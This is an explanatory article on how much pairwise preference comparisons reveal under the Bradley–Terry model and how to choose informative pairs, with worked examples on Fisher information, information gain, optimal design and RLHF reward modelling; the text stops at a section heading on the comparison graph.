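# How much pairwise human preference comparisons tell a learner, and how to choose them

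## Background: pairwise comparisons, scores and the sigmoid link

A pairwise comparison is the question "which of these two is better?" together with a rater's answer. The learner is the procedure that draws conclusions from the answers. Psychologists have used such comparisons since the 1920s to measure qualities that have no natural unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. Statisticians treat the results of sports matches in the same way, and companies that train chatbots now collect comparisons in large numbers.

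*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on training language models, gives two responses to a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. One opens "Golden swimmer, circling slow" and follows the rule. The other opens "In circles bright" and breaks it at the first word. If a rater picks the first poem, the choice shows that this rater preferred it to the other on this occasion. It doesn't show how wide the margin was, whether the rater would choose the same way tomorrow, or whether the poem is good. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, and much less when the learner could have predicted it, as in this case.

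### Scores and the choice model

To get from single choices to something more general, a learner needs an assumption about how choices arise. The usual assumption gives every option a hidden number, its score. The difference between the scores of the two options compared is the score gap, d, and the probability that the first option wins depends on that gap alone:

P(first option wins) = σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d))

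This is the Bradley–Terry model. The S-shaped function σ is called the sigmoid link because it links the score gap to a probability. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the statistical literature, also gives an older form, in which each option has a positive strength γ and the first option wins with probability γ₁/(γ₁ + γ₂). An option with three times the strength of its rival wins three times in four. The score is the logarithm of the strength, so the score gap is the logarithm of the odds.

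| Score gap d | First option wins | Odds | Wins for the second option in 1,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 | 500 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 2.7 to 1 | 269 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 7.4 to 1 | 119 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 55 to 1 | 18 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 403 to 1 | 2 or 3 |

The probability rises steeply when the gap is near zero and then flattens. Increasing the gap from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points, while increasing it from 4 to 6 adds about one and a half. The flat region, where the choice is almost certain and the probability barely changes with the gap, is called saturation.

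The mathematician Ernst Zermelo described the model in the late 1920s. According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023), Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952, and some authors also name it after the psychologist Duncan Luce for his work of 1959. Thurstone had proposed a close relative in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* in 1927. In his model, the perceived value of each option varies between occasions along a normal curve, and the option with the higher perceived value wins, so the normal curve replaces the sigmoid. With suitable scaling, the win probabilities under the two links never differ by more than about 0.01, but the relative difference is large when the gap between scores is large. At a gap of 6, the weaker option wins about one time in 400 under the sigmoid link and about one time in 4,700 under the rescaled normal curve.

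Both models place all options on a single line, which restricts the preferences they can represent. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as it beats B. Fang and colleagues give rock-paper-scissors as a case that no set of scores can reproduce. They also note that n options have n(n−1)/2 separate choice probabilities, which the model describes with n−1 free numbers. For ten options, that is 9 numbers instead of 45. This restriction also makes it possible to learn from few comparisons, because a win for A over B is evidence about how A would do against C.

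### What choices leave undetermined

Choice probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Scores of 2 and 1 predict the same choices as scores of 102 and 101. Statisticians fix the constant by convention, for instance by making the scores sum to zero or setting one option's score to zero. One convention is enough only if the comparisons connect all the options, directly or through other options. If no comparison links two groups of options, a different constant can be added to each group's scores without changing any predictions for the observed comparisons.

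In chatbot training the groups are the prompts, since raters compare answers to the same request. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best way for the language model to respond. The ambiguity is therefore harmless for training, but we can't tell from the choices alone whether an answer to one prompt is better than an answer to another.

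The unit of the scale is just as arbitrary. Raters differ in consistency, and a model can allow for this by multiplying the gap d by a sensitivity β, which is higher for more consistent raters, so that the probability becomes σ(βd). (Papers on language models often use β for something unrelated, the weight of a penalty in training.) A gap of 2 with β = 1 gives the same probability, 88.1%, as a gap of 1 with β = 2, so no number of choices can distinguish the two cases. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), a paper on adapting models to individual users, describes the same problem in a reward built from several weighted components. Multiplying all the weights and the rater's "temperature", which acts as the inverse of sensitivity, by the same factor leaves every choice probability unchanged, so the paper requires the weights to sum to one. Thurstone had resolved both ambiguities at the outset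 by taking one specimen as the origin of the scale and the spread of its perceived values as the unit.

A score gap is therefore always relative to the noise in a rater's judgment. Choices on a single pair can't distinguish a large gap between the answers from a very consistent rater. But if two raters judge the same options and share the same underlying scores, the learner can find out that one is twice as sensitive as the other, because that rater's log odds will be twice as large on every pair. Formulas that omit β assume β = 1.

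### Fitting the scores

The standard way to estimate scores is maximum likelihood: choose the scores under which the recorded answers would have been most probable. Multiplying many probabilities is awkward, so in practice the learner minimizes the negative logarithm of the product, the log-loss:

L = −Σ log σ(s_winner − s_loser)

The sum runs over all comparisons. With natural logarithms, a comparison adds 0.69 to the loss if the learner scores the two options equally, 0.13 if the winner was already ahead by 2, and 2.13 if the winner was behind by 2. To reduce the loss, the learner raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's in proportion to 1 − σ(d), where d is the winner's current lead. This is the probability the learner had given to the opposite result, so a result it had rated as very likely barely changes the scores.

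With two options, if A beats B in 73 comparisons out of 100, the estimated gap between their scores is log(73/27), or 0.99. If A wins all 100, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so there is no finite estimate. A gap of 5 would produce 100 straight wins about half the time and a gap of 50 would do so practically always, so the data hardly distinguish them. Fang and colleagues cite a 1957 theorem for the general case, which says that finite estimates exist exactly when, however the options are divided into two groups, each group contains an option that has beaten some member of the other. The data must therefore include some upsets. When the condition fails, statisticians add a penalty on large scores or a prior belief about them, and the size of the estimated gap then depends a good deal on that addition. Fisher information measures how precisely a given answer determines the gap, and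 it sets the smallest variance an estimate can achieve.

Real raters' choices may not follow the Bradley–Terry model. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that minimizing the log-loss then leads to the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true choice probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. They checked this on artificial data with two sets of choice probabilities that had the same best-fitting scores, one that followed the model and one that did not. After 131,072 comparisons, the estimated scores were close to the best-fitting scores in both cases. The average error in the predicted choice probabilities was 2.8 percentage points where the model held and 6.6 where it did not, and the theory implies that part of the second error would remain with any amount of data. Because of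 the weighting, two learners who show the same raters different pairs can end up with different scores if the model is wrong.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Most current interest in comparisons comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training language models. The model writes two or more responses to a prompt, and raters compare them. A second network, the reward model, takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number, the reward, which serves as the score. It is trained on the comparisons by minimizing the log-loss. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model, now called the policy, so that its responses get higher rewards. A penalty keeps the policy from moving too far from its starting point, because the reward model is reliable only for responses similar to those that raters have judged.

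Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used this method to build InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). They hired about 40 contractors and collected rankings on some 33,000 prompts. Contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, which produced 6 to 36 comparisons. These comparisons were so far from independent that when the team shuffled them together as separate data points, the reward model overfitted after one pass. Contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If every pair had the same score gap and all contractors shared the same scores, that rate would correspond to a gap of about 1.6. Actual pairs vary, so this is only a rough estimate, but it suggests that many of the choices were far from certain.

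Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model without a separate reward model. DPO replaces the score with a scaled logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the new policy to its probability under the starting policy, then minimizes the same log-loss by adjusting the language model directly.

Either method can work from a fixed set of comparisons or from one that grows during training. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, calls these offline and online RLHF. In offline RLHF, the starting policy writes all the responses and raters compare them before training begins. In online RLHF, the learner updates the reward model and the policy after every batch of 64 prompts, and the updated policy writes the next responses. An intermediate version, periodic RLHF,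 collects 400 batches between rounds of training. InstructGPT was close to offline, since most of its comparisons came from early models and some from later ones. The distinction matters because an improving policy starts to write responses unlike the ones raters saw at the start, and the old comparisons may be of little use for estimating differences in score between the new ones.

### Exploration and the cost of labels

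A learner that gathers comparisons during training can choose which ones to request. Exploration here means showing the rater options because the learner expects to learn from the answer, even if it currently rates other options higher. The responses being compared must at least vary, so Asghari and colleagues have the policy sample among its five most probable next tokens (words or pieces of words) when it writes them. A policy that always picked the most probable token would produce the same response twice. Their more ambitious method, information-directed exploration, also tracks the reward model's uncertainty and uses it to select the pair. When people have to use the options shown, exploration can mean giving them worse ones. The theory of dueling bandits measures this loss as regret, the total shortfall compared with always showing the best option.

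Comparisons need to be chosen carefully because labels, the raters' recorded answers, are expensive. In the online experiments of Asghari and colleagues, the policy generates sixteen responses to each prompt, enough for 120 different pairs, and the rater judges one of those pairs. Generating more responses takes only computing time, while collecting human judgments takes contracts, written instructions and weeks of delivery. Lambert describes a smaller contract as costing around $500,000 and expects buyers to throw out much of the early batches for poor quality. Labels also become less useful as the model changes, so stockpiling them is of limited help. Many teams now use AI models as raters to avoid the expense, and the balance between human and AI judgments used for the leading chatbots is not public. AI raters make labels less expensive, but each comparison still gives only one of two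 possible answers.

### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on how much a learner can learn from comparisons and how to choose them, and they deserve different degrees of trust. Calculations and proofs give exact amounts and guarantees, but these hold for real raters only to the extent that the raters behave as the model assumes. Experiments with simulated raters test whole training methods at a scale that nobody could afford with people. In Asghari and colleagues, for example, the simulated rater is a large reward model trained on human choices. Its answers follow the Bradley–Terry formula by construction, so success in those experiments shows that a method works when the formula is true.

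Experiments on labelled pools start with pairs that raters have already judged, hide the judgements, and let a method choose which to reveal. When people supplied the labels, the noise is human, but the method can choose only from pairs that someone else collected. Studies of human judges test the assumptions themselves, such as whether choices become more predictable as the gap in scores widens, and whether tired or hurried people answer differently. Records from deployed systems, such as search engines and public chatbot rankings, come closest to actual use. They seldom show what a different way of choosing pairs would have achieved, because the operators usually used only one.

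## Calculation: how much one comparison tells

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a learner can calculate how informative a comparison is likely to be before asking for it. Fisher information is a common measure when the learner is estimating a number, such as a score gap, and already has a rough idea of its value. If the learner has several hypotheses, another common measure is information gain, which is how far one answer is expected to narrow them down. Both measures depend on the local slope, the rate at which the choice probability changes with the score gap.

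### Fisher information about a score gap

Suppose a rater with sensitivity β compares two options whose scores differ by d. Let y be 1 if the first option wins and 0 if it loses. The logarithm of the probability of the answer is

y log σ(βd) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(βd))

and its derivative with respect to d is β(y − σ(βd)), the sensitivity times the difference between the result and its probability. This derivative is the push that the answer gives to the estimate of d, and Fisher information is its variance. Since y is a biased coin flip with variance σ(βd)(1 − σ(βd)), the result is

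I(d) = β² σ(βd)(1 − σ(βd)) = β² σ'(βd)

The slides for Stanford's course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* use an equivalent definition based on the curvature of the log-probability. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, derives the same formula and notes that its maximum is β²/4, which a comparison reaches when the rater is equally likely to choose either option. At that point, one answer from a rater gives as much information as four answers from a rater who is half as sensitive.

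Information from independent answers adds, so n answers provide n × I. By the Cramér–Rao bound, no unbiased estimate from them can have a variance below 1/(n × I). The standard error is the square root of the variance, so a standard error of 0.2 takes at least 25/I comparisons. At that standard error, if the true gap is 1, the estimate will usually fall between 0.6 and 1.4, which corresponds to a choice probability between 65% and 80%. The table gives the numbers for β = 1.

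| Gap d | Local slope | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.2 | Expected wins for the weaker option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 100 | 50 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 127 | 34 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 238 | 28 |
| 4 | 0.0177 | 1,415 | 25 |
| 6 | 0.00247 | 10,136 | 25 |
| 10 | 0.0000454 | 550,712 | 25 |

The last column shows why the one before it rises so steeply. To reach this precision at a large gap, the learner needs about 25 wins by the weaker option, and at a gap of 10 the weaker option wins only about once in 22,000 comparisons. Nearly all the other answers just confirm that the gap is large. These figures also assume enough data for the bound to be a good approximation. If a learner stopped after 1,000 comparisons at a gap of 10, there is a 96% chance that the weaker option would never have won, which would leave the learner with no finite estimate.

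Chen, Gao and Zhang (2021), in *Optimal Full Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, express the same point as an inequality, with the local slope at most e^(−|d|). Once the gap is large, each extra unit multiplies the required number of comparisons by about 2.7. They illustrate this with four players whose scores are 201, 200, 199 and 0. The two best players never meet, so the learner must compare them through their games against the others. The third player loses to the best player 88% of the time and to the second-best 73% of the time, and enough games will reveal that difference. The fourth player loses every game to both, so those games don't help tell the two apart.

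This loss comes from recording only who won. Chen and colleagues compare this with a model in which each game produces a number, like a margin of victory, equal to the score gap plus normally distributed noise. In that model, a game between a champion and a beginner is as informative about the gap as a game between equals.

Saturation also works in the other direction. When probabilities are close to 0 or 1, a small error in a probability implies a large error in the gap. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, consider data in which option A beats C 99% of the time and C beats B 2% of the time. Two models trained on these data might put the probability that A beats C at 98.01% and 99.99%. That looks like a small disagreement, but the corresponding gaps are 3.9 and 9.2. When the models combine these gaps with the result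 for C against B, one gives A an even chance of beating B and the other gives it 99.5%. (The paper prints 96%, but its own formula gives 99.5%.)

### Which gap is most informative?

If a learner wants to know the size of one pair's gap, the table implies that it should ask about evenly matched options. The same rule holds in ability testing, where the Stanford slides derive it from a model of a person answering test questions. In that model, each extra unit of ability raises the log odds of a correct answer by one unit on every question. The best question is the one where the probability of a correct answer rises fastest with ability, which is the one the person has an even chance of answering correctly.

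Matters are different when many pairs share a parameter. Suppose car parks differ only in how far they are from the office, and each extra minute of walking lowers the score by an unknown amount w. Two car parks z minutes apart then have a score gap of wz. A small change in w changes this gap by z times as much, and the Fisher information about w is

I(w) = z² σ'(wz)

If the walks are equally long, z is zero and the comparison gives no information about w, even though the slope is at its steepest. A larger difference in walking time makes the answer depend more strongly on w, but also moves the pair towards saturation. The best compromise maximises u²σ'(u), where u is the gap wz. Setting the derivative to zero gives u(2σ(u) − 1) = 2, whose positive solution is u = 2.399. At that gap, the better option wins 91.7% of the time.

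Toner, Grant-Muller and colleagues derived this optimum for surveys in which people choose between hypothetical journeys, in *Anything You Can Do, We Can Do Better*, a 1998 transport conference paper. Survey designers at the time preferred marginal choices because they thought these carried the most information. At the optimum, the information is 0.439/w², so the standard error after n comparisons is at least 1.51w/√n. Any gap between 1.6 and 3.4 provides at least 80% of the maximum information.

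However, the learner needs an estimate of w to choose a pair with the optimal gap. If its guess is off by a factor of two, a pair meant to have a gap of 2.4 will have a gap of 1.2 or 4.8, and will give 58% or 42% of the maximum information. If the guess is off by a factor of three, the figures are 31% and 9%. Overshooting the gap loses more information than undershooting it, which fits Toner and colleagues' advice to assume parameters somewhat larger than expected, since that makes the differences between options smaller. *Optimal Designs for the Bradley-Terry Paired Comparison Model* shows that the structure of the best design changes substantially with the unknown parameters, and proposes designs that perform reasonably well whatever the parameters' values.

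The best gap also changes if the learner has to estimate something else at the same time. For example, raters may favour whichever option appears first, which adds a constant to every gap. *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (2015) gives the design that makes the joint region of uncertainty for the slope and the constant as small as possible. This design splits the questions equally between gaps of +1.54 and −1.54, where the better option wins 82% of the time. Toner and colleagues had found that their rule failed when they included a constant, and they left the problem open.

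A learner that needs only to identify the better option should prefer a large gap. Let p be the probability that the better option wins a comparison. If the learner goes by the majority of n answers, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of choosing the wrong option by exp(−2n(p − ½)²). This bound falls below 5% after 604 comparisons at a gap of 0.2 and after 11 at a gap of 2. Fewer are actually needed. A normal approximation gives about 270 for a gap of 0.2, and an exact calculation gives three for a gap of 2. Xing shows that no procedure can reach a 5% error rate with fewer than 82 comparisons at a gap of 0.2. In both Hoeffding's and Xing's bounds, halving a small gap roughly quadruples the number of comparisons, because the number grows with the inverse square of the gap.

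The next table sets out the number of comparisons needed for each purpose.

| Gap | To estimate the gap with a standard error of 0.2 | To estimate w with a standard error of 10% | To decide which option is better (Hoeffding, 5% error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 101 | 10,100 | 604 |
| 1 | 127 | 509 | 29 |
| 2 | 238 | 238 | 11 |
| 2.4 | 328 | 228 | 9 |
| 4 | 1,415 | 354 | 7 |
| 6 | 10,136 | 1,126 | 7 |
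| 10 | 550,712 | 22,028 | 6 |

The most informative gap depends on what the learner is trying to learn. A gap of zero is best for learning the size of the gap, a gap of about 2.4 is best for learning a shared parameter, and the largest possible gap is best for learning the direction of the preference. However, a learner can't make two given options further apart, and it often knows in advance which option will win when the gap is large. The figures for direction assume that the learner starts without that knowledge.

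Toner and colleagues tested the 2.4 rule in a summer 1996 survey of staff at the University of Leeds. Each questionnaire contained nine choices between parking options that differed in permit cost, time spent looking for a space and walking time to work. One version used a standard design, and the second used pairs with predicted gaps close to 2.4. In theory, the second design would double the ratio of the estimate to its standard error for search time and walking time, equivalent to quadrupling the number of respondents. After the team adjusted for the different numbers of replies (121 and 152), the ratio actually improved by 24% for search time, 47% for walking time and 4% for cost.

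Respondents to the new version also gave noisier answers, although its choices should have been easier. The fitted weights were between 30% and 41% of those from the standard version. With those weights, the eight pairs designed to have gaps near 2.4 had gaps of only 0.3 to 2.3. Toner and colleagues suggest that people may have struggled with figures that weren't round numbers, or may not have taken such extreme options seriously. We can't tell from a single survey which explanation is right, but either would mean that sensitivity depends partly on the question. The calculation treats sensitivity as fixed, so it will overstate the benefit of a wider gap if widening the gap also makes raters less consistent.

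### Consistent raters and useful noise

A rater's sensitivity β affects the information about a gap d in the same way that z affects the information about w. In the formula β²σ'(βd), β appears both as a squared multiplier and inside the slope σ'. For a fixed gap, the information therefore peaks when βd is about 2.4, so the best rater for measuring the gap has a sensitivity of about 2.4/d. This is 4.8 for a gap of 0.5 and 0.6 for a gap of 4.

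At a gap of 4 and a target standard error of 0.2, the learner needs about 910 answers from a rater with β = 0.6, who picks the weaker option 8% of the time. It needs 1,415 answers from a rater with β = 1, and about 450,000 from a rater with β = 3, who picks the weaker option about six times in a million. A very noisy rater also requires many answers, about 10,400 at β = 0.1. These figures assume that β is known. If the goal is only to learn which option is better, a more consistent rater is always preferable.

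In the extreme case, a perfectly consistent rater always chooses the better option, whether it is ahead by 0.1 or by 100, so the choices reveal the order of the options but not the distances between them. The same problem arises when filling in a large table of numbers from the signs, plus or minus, of some of its entries. *1-Bit Matrix Completion* (2012) shows that without noise this problem has no unique solution, even if the learner knows the table's overall scale and sees every sign. Adding suitable random noise before the signs are taken makes it solvable.

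*An overview of low-rank matrix recovery from incomplete observations* (2016) compares the effect to dithering, the practice of adding noise to a signal before rounding it. Without noise, the sign of 0.3 is always plus. With added random noise that follows the sigmoid link, the sign is plus 57% of the time for a value of 0.3 and 95% of the time for a value of 3, so the learner can estimate the value from the proportion of pluses. In comparisons, the frequency of upsets likewise lets the learner estimate the size of the gap between two items.

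*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives a related result for raters who compare stretches of behaviour in a sequential task. If they always prefer the stretch with the higher total reward, there are tasks in which no preference model can recover a reward function equivalent to the true one. The paper also quotes an earlier warning that such recovery depends on the precise structure of the noise. For example, if the weaker option wins once in 400 comparisons, the estimated gap is 6.0 under the sigmoid link and 4.8 under the rescaled normal curve, so the learner's estimate of a large gap depends partly on the curve it assumes.

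Even a perfectly consistent rater, whose answers contain no noise, can reveal how much a difference is worth if the options include something measurable that the learner can vary, such as a price. Toner and colleagues describe a set of nine choices in which a faster journey costs between 0.75 and 4 pence for each minute saved. A consistent traveller who pays 1.50 pence but refuses to pay 1.67 values a minute somewhere between those two prices. By choosing each price to halve the remaining range, a learner could narrow it about a thousandfold in ten questions. Comparisons between two essays or two chatbot answers usually don't include a quantity that can be varied this way.

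### Information gain

Fisher information describes the neighbourhood of one value of the gap. A learner that is still unsure whether the gap is positive or negative needs a measure that covers all the values it considers possible. Information gain is the expected fall in its uncertainty from one answer. Uncertainty here means entropy, which for a choice with probability p is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

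The entropy is 1 bit for an even choice, 0.53 bits for an 88% favourite and zero for a certain result. Each hypothesis about the gap predicts some probability p that the first option will win, and

information gain = h(average of p) − average of h(p)

The averages are over the hypotheses, weighted by how likely the learner thinks each one is. The first term measures how unpredictable the answer is to the learner now. The second measures how unpredictable it would still be if the learner knew the true gap, which is due to the rater's noise. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the unpredictability that the answer can resolve.

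*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) popularised this form of the calculation. The more direct approach is to imagine each possible answer to each candidate question, update the learner's beliefs about the hypotheses and measure the entropy of those beliefs. This is slow when there are many questions and often impossible when the hypotheses are complicated. The two approaches give the same number because, on average, learning the answer reduces uncertainty about the hypotheses by as much as learning the correct hypothesis would reduce uncertainty about the answer. Working with the entropy of the answer requires only the learner's current beliefs. The paper also shows that the method extends from classifying single items to comparing pairs.

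In the table below, the learner assigns equal probability to two possible gaps, and the rater has β = 1. The last row shows a pair of identical options, whose gap is zero under both hypotheses.

| Possible gaps | Average probability that the first option wins | Entropy of the average (bits) | Average entropy (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 or −2 | 50% | 1.000 | 0.527 | 0.473 |
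| +0.2 or −0.2 | 50% | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| 5 or 7 | 99.6% | 0.0360 | 0.0342 | 0.0018 |
| 0 or 0 | 50% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |

With gaps of +2 or −2, a win for the first option raises the probability of the +2 hypothesis from 50% to 88%. With gaps of +0.2 or −0.2, a win raises the probability of the +0.2 hypothesis only to 55%, because a win is almost as likely under the −0.2 hypothesis. The learner would need at least 66 such answers to gain as much information as one answer in the first row provides.

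If the gap is either 5 or 7, the first option wins nearly every comparison, and a win raises the probability of the larger gap only from 50% to 50.1%. A loss would raise the probability of the smaller gap to 88%, but the learner can expect only about four losses in 1,000 comparisons. The learner therefore gains less information than in the second row, even though the two hypotheses are 2 units apart here and only 0.4 units apart there. A learner can be very unsure about a gap in the saturated region and still expect to learn almost nothing by asking about it.

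### The approximation for small uncertainty

When the possible gaps lie close together, the formula for information gain simplifies. Suppose they are centred on d with variance V, and β = 1. The predicted probabilities then have a variance of about σ'(d)²V, since the slope converts differences in the gap into differences in probability. The entropy curve bends downwards, so the average entropy is lower than the entropy of the average. To second order, the difference is half the curvature times the variance of the probabilities. If entropy is measured with natural logarithms, in units called nats, the curvature has size 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 1/σ'(d). One factor of the slope cancels, and

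information gain ≈ ½ σ'(d) V nats

Multiplying by 1.44 converts the result to bits. Xing proves the version with sensitivity β, which multiplies the slope by β². Since β²σ'(βd) is the Fisher information, the information gain is about half the Fisher information times the learner's current variance.

For a gap of +0.2 or −0.2, the variance is 0.04 and the approximation gives 0.0072 bits, which matches the exact figure. For a gap of 5 or 7, the variance is 1 and the approximation gives 0.0018 bits, which also matches. For a gap of +2 or −2, the variance is 4 and the approximation gives 0.72 bits instead of the exact 0.47, because the slope changes a lot between −2 and +2. The approximation is reliable only where the slope is nearly constant over the range of plausible gaps.

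A good pair combines a steep slope with a gap the learner is unsure about. For car parks that differ only in walking time, the variance of the gap is z² times the variance of w, so the approximation again gives z²σ'(wz) and the optimum of 2.4. The Stanford slides extend this to scores that depend on many features by replacing the single variance with a matrix. They rank pairs by log(1 + slope × variance of the gap), which, for a single question, gives the same order as the approximation.

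### Uncertain answers and informative answers

Three of the four pairs in the information gain table have an average prediction of 50%, yet their information gains range from zero to almost half a bit. A learner that chose the question whose answer it found hardest to predict would rank these three equally. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), a study of robots that learn what their users want, shows that volume removal, a leading method for choosing questions, has this fault. With two options, the method favours questions whose answers the robot considers equally likely. The paper proves that showing the user the same option twice is therefore one of the method's best solutions, though this question is one of the worst under information gain.

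The paper concludes from the formula's second term that a robot maximising information gain looks for questions whose answers it can't predict but the user finds easy. In the ideal case, half of the plausible hypotheses predict a near-certain win for one option and half for the other, so the answer gives almost one bit of information. The paper also assigns each question a penalty, for example for the user's time, and the robot stops asking when no remaining question has an expected information gain larger than its penalty.

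Houlsby and colleagues trace the same mistake to a rule called maximum entropy sampling, which uses only the first term. The rule is sound when every measurement is equally noisy, because the second term is then constant and doesn't affect the choice. But the noise in a comparison depends on the gap and is greatest for an even match, so the rule can lead a learner to keep asking about pairs on which even a fully informed observer would have to guess.

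Answers can split evenly even when two options have very different scores. Xing points out that a rater who pays no attention to the relevant difference has β = 0 and chooses each option with probability 1/2, however large the gap. Each answer then has the maximum entropy of 1 bit but carries no information about the scores.

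## Theory of estimation: what a whole set of comparisons can recover

A learner usually has many scores to estimate, and comparing two options also affects the estimates for other options. The information in a set of comparisons therefore depends on how the pairs connect the options, as well as on the gap between the two scores in each pair.

### The information matrix

Suppose each option has m measured features and its score is a weighted sum of them, with unknown weights θ. In language-model work, the features are often the numbers in a network's last layer. If two options have a feature difference z, their score gap is θ·z, and the Fisher information from a set of comparisons is the matrix

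M = Σ σ'(θ·z) z zᵀ

Here zzᵀ is the m-by-m matrix of products of the entries of z. With a single feature, each term is z²σ'(wz), as in the car park example. The learner can use M to predict how precisely it can estimate the gap between any two options, even if no rater has compared them. If their features differ by v, the variance of the estimated gap is at least vᵀM⁻¹v.

To keep this variance small, the comparisons must cover every direction in which the options differ. If every extra sentence in an answer came with the same extra amount of politeness, the data could determine the combined effect of length and politeness but not their separate effects, and M would have no inverse. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't separate the two effects. The comparisons must also avoid saturation, because a pair with a gap of 10 adds almost nothing to M, even if it is the only pair that covers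 some direction.

Poor coverage does particular harm when the learner picks the option with the highest estimated score. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) construct a problem with four options in which this choice falls short of the best option by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the learner has. The estimate for a rarely compared option can be far too high, which makes the learner more likely to pick it. Zhu and colleagues instead judge each option by the low end of its confidence interval, and the shortfall then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

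### D-optimal design

To compare two sets of questions, a learner has to reduce each set's matrix M to a single number. A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of M. The plausible values of θ form an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to 1/√det M, so this design minimises that volume. The Stanford slides list two alternatives. A-optimal designs minimise the average variance of the weights, and E-optimal designs maximise the information in the direction where it is lowest.

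A greedy learner picks one pair at a time, always the one that increases the determinant most. A comparison multiplies the determinant by

1 + σ'(θ·z) zᵀM⁻¹z

which is one plus the slope times the current variance of the gap. For example, suppose a learner describes chatbot answers by points for accuracy and brevity, and estimates that a point of either adds 1 to the score. It has information of 20 about the weight of accuracy and 2 about the weight of brevity, so the standard errors are 0.22 and 0.71.

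| Difference in accuracy | Difference in brevity | Estimated gap | Slope | Variance of the gap | Determinant multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.105 | 0.2 | 1.02 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.105 | 2.0 | 1.21 |
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 0.0025 | 18.0 | 1.04 |
| 2 | −2 | 0 | 0.25 | 2.2 | 1.55 |
| 6 | −6 | 0 | 0.25 | 19.8 | 5.95 |

With a single feature, a larger difference always means a wider gap, which is why the best gap was a compromise at 2.4. With several features, an advantage in one can cancel a disadvantage in another, so a rater can find it hard to choose between very different options. The last row overstates the pair's value, because the estimated gap has a standard error of 4.4 and the true gap may well be in the saturated region. Averaged over the plausible gaps, the slope is about 0.08 instead of 0.25. The pair is still the best in the table, but by a smaller margin.

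The slopes in M depend on the unknown θ, so a greedy learner has to keep updating its estimate. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, avoid this by replacing every slope with a lower bound. The matrix then depends only on the features, so the learner can plan all its questions before collecting any labels. In their setting no score gap exceeds 2, so the slopes lie between 0.105 and 0.25 and ignoring the differences does little harm. With a wider score range, such a plan could use many labels on saturated pairs.

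They also extend Kiefer and Wolfowitz's 1960 theorem that the design with the largest determinant also minimises the worst prediction error over the pool. This design needs at most m(m+1)/2 different questions, however large the pool. Choosing questions at random gives no such guarantee about the worst error. If only one question in 2,000 involves a particular feature, a random sampler will ask it about once in 2,000 labels. In a simulation with 2,000 real questions and five answers to each, the design needed 150 simulated rankings to reach the accuracy that the best competing method reached with 500.

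### Measuring a large gap in steps

Suppose A scores 6 points more than C, and the learner has n labels to measure the gap. If it uses them all to compare A with C, its estimate has a variance of 1/(nσ'(6)), or about 405/n. But if an option B lies halfway between them, the learner can use half the labels to compare A with B and half to compare B with C. Its estimate of each 3-point gap then has a variance of about 44/n. The errors are independent, so the variances add, and the estimate of the full gap has a variance of about 89/n.

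In general, if s equal steps cover a gap of D, each step gets n/s labels and the variance of the total is

s²/(n σ'(D/s)) = D²/(n u²σ'(u)), where u = D/s

The best step size u maximises u²σ'(u), so it is again about 2.4.

| Number of steps | Variance for a gap of 6 | Variance for a gap of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 405/n | 22,028/n |
| 2 | 89/n | 602/n |
| 3 | 86/n | 271/n |
| 4 | 107/n | 228/n |
| 5 | 141/n | 238/n |
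| 10 | 437/n | 509/n |

To measure a gap of 10 with a standard error of 0.2, the learner needs 550,712 direct comparisons, or about 5,700 in total if it goes through intermediate options in four steps. At the best step size, the variance is about 2.3D²/n for a gap D and n comparisons, so the number of comparisons needed for a given precision grows with the square of the gap. With direct comparisons, that number grows exponentially, which the learner can avoid if there are options in between.

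The intermediate option doesn't have to be exactly halfway. If B divides the gap of 6 into 2 and 4, and the learner puts 71% of its labels on the wider gap, the variance is about 113/n. Some pools have no suitable option, though. For example, there may be nothing between a program that runs and one that crashes. The method also assumes that gaps add up along the chain, as they do in the Bradley–Terry model. If raters compare A and B on accuracy but B and C on style, the sum may be a poor predictor of how they would choose between A and C.

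### The comparison graph

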